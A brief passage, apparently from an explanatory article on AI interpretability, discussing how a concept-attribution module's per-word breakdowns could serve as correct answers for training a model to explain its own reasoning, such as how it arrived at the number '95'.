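The two approaches could be combined. Li and colleagues had to run separate experiments to find out what their model was doing before they could train it to explain itself. Steerling's module provides a breakdown for every word the model writes, and developers could use these breakdowns as the correct answers in training. A model trained this way might learn to report which concepts raised the score of "95", but it would need correct answers about the layers underneath to learn to report how it added the numbers.
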